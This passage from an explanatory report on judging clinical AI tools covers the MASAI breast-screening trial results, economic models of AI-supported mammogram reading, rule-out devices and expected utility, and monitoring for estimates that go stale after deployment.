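A larger randomised trial is under way in eight Maryland hospitals. According to Syfrah, it was planned to include 150,000 patients and start in February 2026. Wards will start at different times, using a sepsis score, a general deterioration score or both. The main outcome is how soon staff measure a patient's vital signs after a score rises, so the trial should give a good estimate of staff response. The estimate of *e* will depend on the secondary outcomes, such as cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care.

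### What the Swedish trial settles

Breast screening has better evidence. The Swedish trial described earlier, known as MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The table combines Gommers and colleagues' published results with the counts given earlier.

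| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers found | 420 | 355 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in recall was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and there was no sign of a difference in specificity. In this programme, radiologists with AI support found more cancers without a measurable increase in false alarms. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also suggests that the extra follow-up was worthwhile. With AI support, radiologists called back 2.2% of women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000. Without it, they called back 2.0% and found 5.1 per 1,000. About half of the additional callbacks therefore found a cancer, although rounding makes this figure imprecise.

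The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher. The result meets that goal but does not establish that the rate fell.

The value of the extra detections is also unclear. AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. The other 65 may be cancers that would have appeared more than two years later or would never have caused trouble. The difference may also be partly chance, since two random groups rarely have exactly the same number of cancers. Finding a dangerous tumour several years early may be very valuable, but finding one that would never have caused trouble (overdiagnosis) has a negative value. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive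 types (43 compared with 59), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

The published results do not show whether AI support reduces deaths from breast cancer. Finding out would take longer follow-up and probably a larger trial. The results also do not include an estimate of net savings. AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work, but a programme has to weigh that against the price of the software and the cost of treating the additional cancers.

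### Two economic models beside the trial

Economic models fill these gaps with assumptions. The Singapore model (Wang, 2026) simulated 50 years of follow-up for 10,000 women aged 50 to 69 who have a mammogram every two years.

| Reading strategy | Cost (US dollars) | QALYs gained compared with two radiologists | Net benefit at $50,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | $19.18 million | 0 | $0 |
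| One radiologist and AI | $18.86 million | 15.9 | $1.1 million |
| AI alone | $20.53 million | 72.0 | $2.3 million |

Wang recommends a phased approach that keeps a radiologist involved and calls it the most economically favourable. However, at the study's limit of $50,000 per QALY, AI alone has twice the net benefit of a radiologist and AI combined. The combination has the higher net benefit only if a QALY is valued at less than about $29,700, the cost of each additional QALY gained by removing the radiologist.

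MASAI's much stronger support for the combination is still a good reason to prefer it. The trial supports the assumption that a programme can reduce radiologists' work without losing recall or specificity, but only for a system that keeps the second radiologist for high-risk women. Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the trial provides no evidence about AI reading alone, which is the source of the model's largest gain.

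Specificity was the most influential input in Wang's model. In a population like MASAI's, losing one percentage point of specificity would add about 99 false positives per 10,000 women, compared with about 64 cancers found by the whole programme in the same number of women. MASAI measured specificity in Swedish clinics to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but Singapore would need to check it with its own radiologists and patients. It could do this fairly cheaply with a silent run.

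The British model, *Cost-Effectiveness of AI for Risk-Stratified Breast Cancer Screening*, covers a different use of AI, in which software estimates each woman's risk of developing cancer in the next few years and the programme uses this to decide when to invite her again. The best schedule ranged from every year for women at the highest risk to every six years for those at the lowest. Compared with screening everyone every three years, this schedule reduced the average number of screens per woman from 4.68 to 3.22, saved about £61 per woman and gained 0.014 QALYs per woman. At £20,000 per QALY, the net benefit is £346 per woman, or £60.4 million a year. The model also predicts 834 fewer deaths from breast cancer among 174,523 women.

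MASAI supports very little of this. Its false-positive rate of 1.5% is at the lower end of the range used in the model, but the trial did not change how often women were screened. The main risk of a six-year gap is that a cancer grows in a woman whom the software rated low-risk. Measuring that risk would require a trial that assigns women to different intervals.

Some of the gain is less speculative because it doesn't depend on finding cancers earlier. Having 1.46 fewer screens spares each woman some discomfort and some risk of a false alarm. With the model's own values, this adds about 0.004 to 0.005 QALYs before discounting, perhaps a quarter to a third of the total gain. However, the average gain in the model's probabilistic analysis is £1,263 per woman, nearly four times the main estimate. The two are normally close. A gap this large means that either the distributions are not centred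 on the main values or the model responds very unevenly to changes in those values, and a buyer should find out which before relying on either figure.

### Higher precision without higher value

A rule-out device is software that removes mammograms it classifies as clear, so that no radiologist reads them. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, point out a problem with testing such devices on past readings. Removing mammograms can only cancel callbacks that radiologists made, so recall can't rise and specificity can't fall. Precision will rise if the device is any better than guessing, so an increase in precision is not evidence that the device is worth using.

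Fan and colleagues re-examined a test on 26,540 American mammograms. The device removed 19.3% of them, which lowered recall from 90.6% to 90.1% and raised specificity from 93.5% to 94.2%. Precision, calculated from these figures, rose from 8.9% to 9.9%. To weigh the loss in recall against the gain in specificity, Fan and colleagues used an earlier estimate that finding a cancer is worth as much as avoiding 162 false callbacks. That estimate is based on how American radiologists behave and assumes that they balance finding cancers against avoiding false callbacks correctly.

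At a base rate of 0.7%, the device would avoid about 70 false callbacks per 10,000 women but miss an extra 0.35 cancers, which is as bad as 57 false callbacks. The net gain is equivalent to 13 fewer false callbacks, which Fan and colleagues found was not statistically significant. The fall in sensitivity corresponds to about one extra missed cancer in the whole dataset, and a second would have turned the gain into a loss.

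A Norwegian study that they also re-examined shows the conflict more clearly. The first three columns come from the published rates, and the last compares each option with removing nothing.

| Mammograms removed | Cancers found per 10,000 | False callbacks per 10,000 | Precision | False callbacks avoided per cancer missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 259 | 19% | – |
| 30% | 60 | 200 | 23% | 59 |
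| 50% | 58 | 152 | 28% | 36 |
| 70% | 53 | 67 | 44% | 24 |

Removing 70% of the mammograms more than doubles precision, but it is an improvement only for the few people who would accept missing a cancer to avoid 24 false callbacks.

This comparison leaves out the radiologists' time, which is the main reason to buy such a device. Removing 70% would spare them from reading 7,000 mammograms for every eight cancers missed, and a programme short of radiologists might use that time to find more than eight cancers elsewhere. Newer software may also miss fewer cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a later Norwegian study in which a similar strategy cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening, compared with a loss of 13% in the table above. The later study also used past readings, so it can't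 show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the suspicious cases.

### A correction that helped some systems and harmed others

Even the direction of an effect can vary from place to place. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, studied software that searches medical records for relevant passages. This software is not a screening tool, but the deployment decision has the same structure. A mathematical correction to how the software represents text, which takes little compute, improved search results in six configurations and worsened them in seven. The average gain and the average loss were almost equal.

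Applying the correction everywhere is worthwhile only if the share of systems it helps exceeds a break-even threshold. The formula is the same as for break-even precision, with systems in place of flags, and here it gives 50%. If an improvement in the search results helped patients only half as much as an equal deterioration harmed them, the threshold would be 67%. The correction cost about €1,500 over five years, which is too little to affect the result, but a low price could easily persuade a hospital to install it without testing.

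Mikkelsen then tried to determine from published descriptions of 55 systems which ones the correction would help, but the descriptions did not contain enough information. Nobody had tested the correction on any of the systems. Results from standard test data were not fully reliable either, because one configuration did worse on that data but better on records from two American hospitals. A hospital would therefore have to test the correction on its own records.

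A very small test could be worse than none. The correction passed a 10-document test for about two-thirds of the configurations it harmed, and a 75-document test for fewer than 3% of them. If the correction has a 6 in 13 chance of helping, a hospital that relied on the 10-document test would do worse, on average, than one that left its software unchanged.

### Signs that an estimate has gone stale

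An estimate that is right when a hospital buys a tool can be wrong two years later. Some signs of this appear long before anyone can measure the outcomes again.

| Sign | Inputs to estimate again |
|---|---|
| The share of people flagged changes at the same cut-off | Base rate, recall, precision |
| More cases appear among unflagged people | Recall, calibration |
| Staff act on fewer flags, or act later | *e* |
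| Follow-up takes more time or costs more | *b*, *c* |
| Usual care improves | The comparison, and the number of cases found anyway |
| The developer updates the model, or the format of the data changes | Recall and precision, starting with a new silent run |

The share of people flagged is the easiest figure to monitor because it needs no follow-up. If the illustrative tool starts flagging 9% of people instead of 6%, something has changed, but this figure alone doesn't show whether people are sicker or a laboratory has changed its units.

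The number of cases among unflagged people is more informative, because treating flagged people does not change it. The illustrative tool misses about 80 cases per 10,000 people screened. Chance alone could produce a count anywhere from about 62 to 98, so a hospital that screens only 1,000 people a year would take a long time to notice a problem.

When outcomes take months or years to appear, a hospital can check an earlier one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests, for example, that a hospital could monitor a model of 30-day survival by checking how well it predicts survival to day five. This can reveal problems with the model sooner, but it doesn't show whether the treatment still works.

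A newer version of a tool can also make an old estimate obsolete. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first Epic Sepsis Model, three years after the second came out. Their estimates should compare the first version with the second as well as with no alerts. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

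The break-even values from a sensitivity analysis can serve as alarm limits. Someone also has to recalculate the whole estimate from time to time because, as shown earlier, two inputs can together cause a loss before either reaches its limit.
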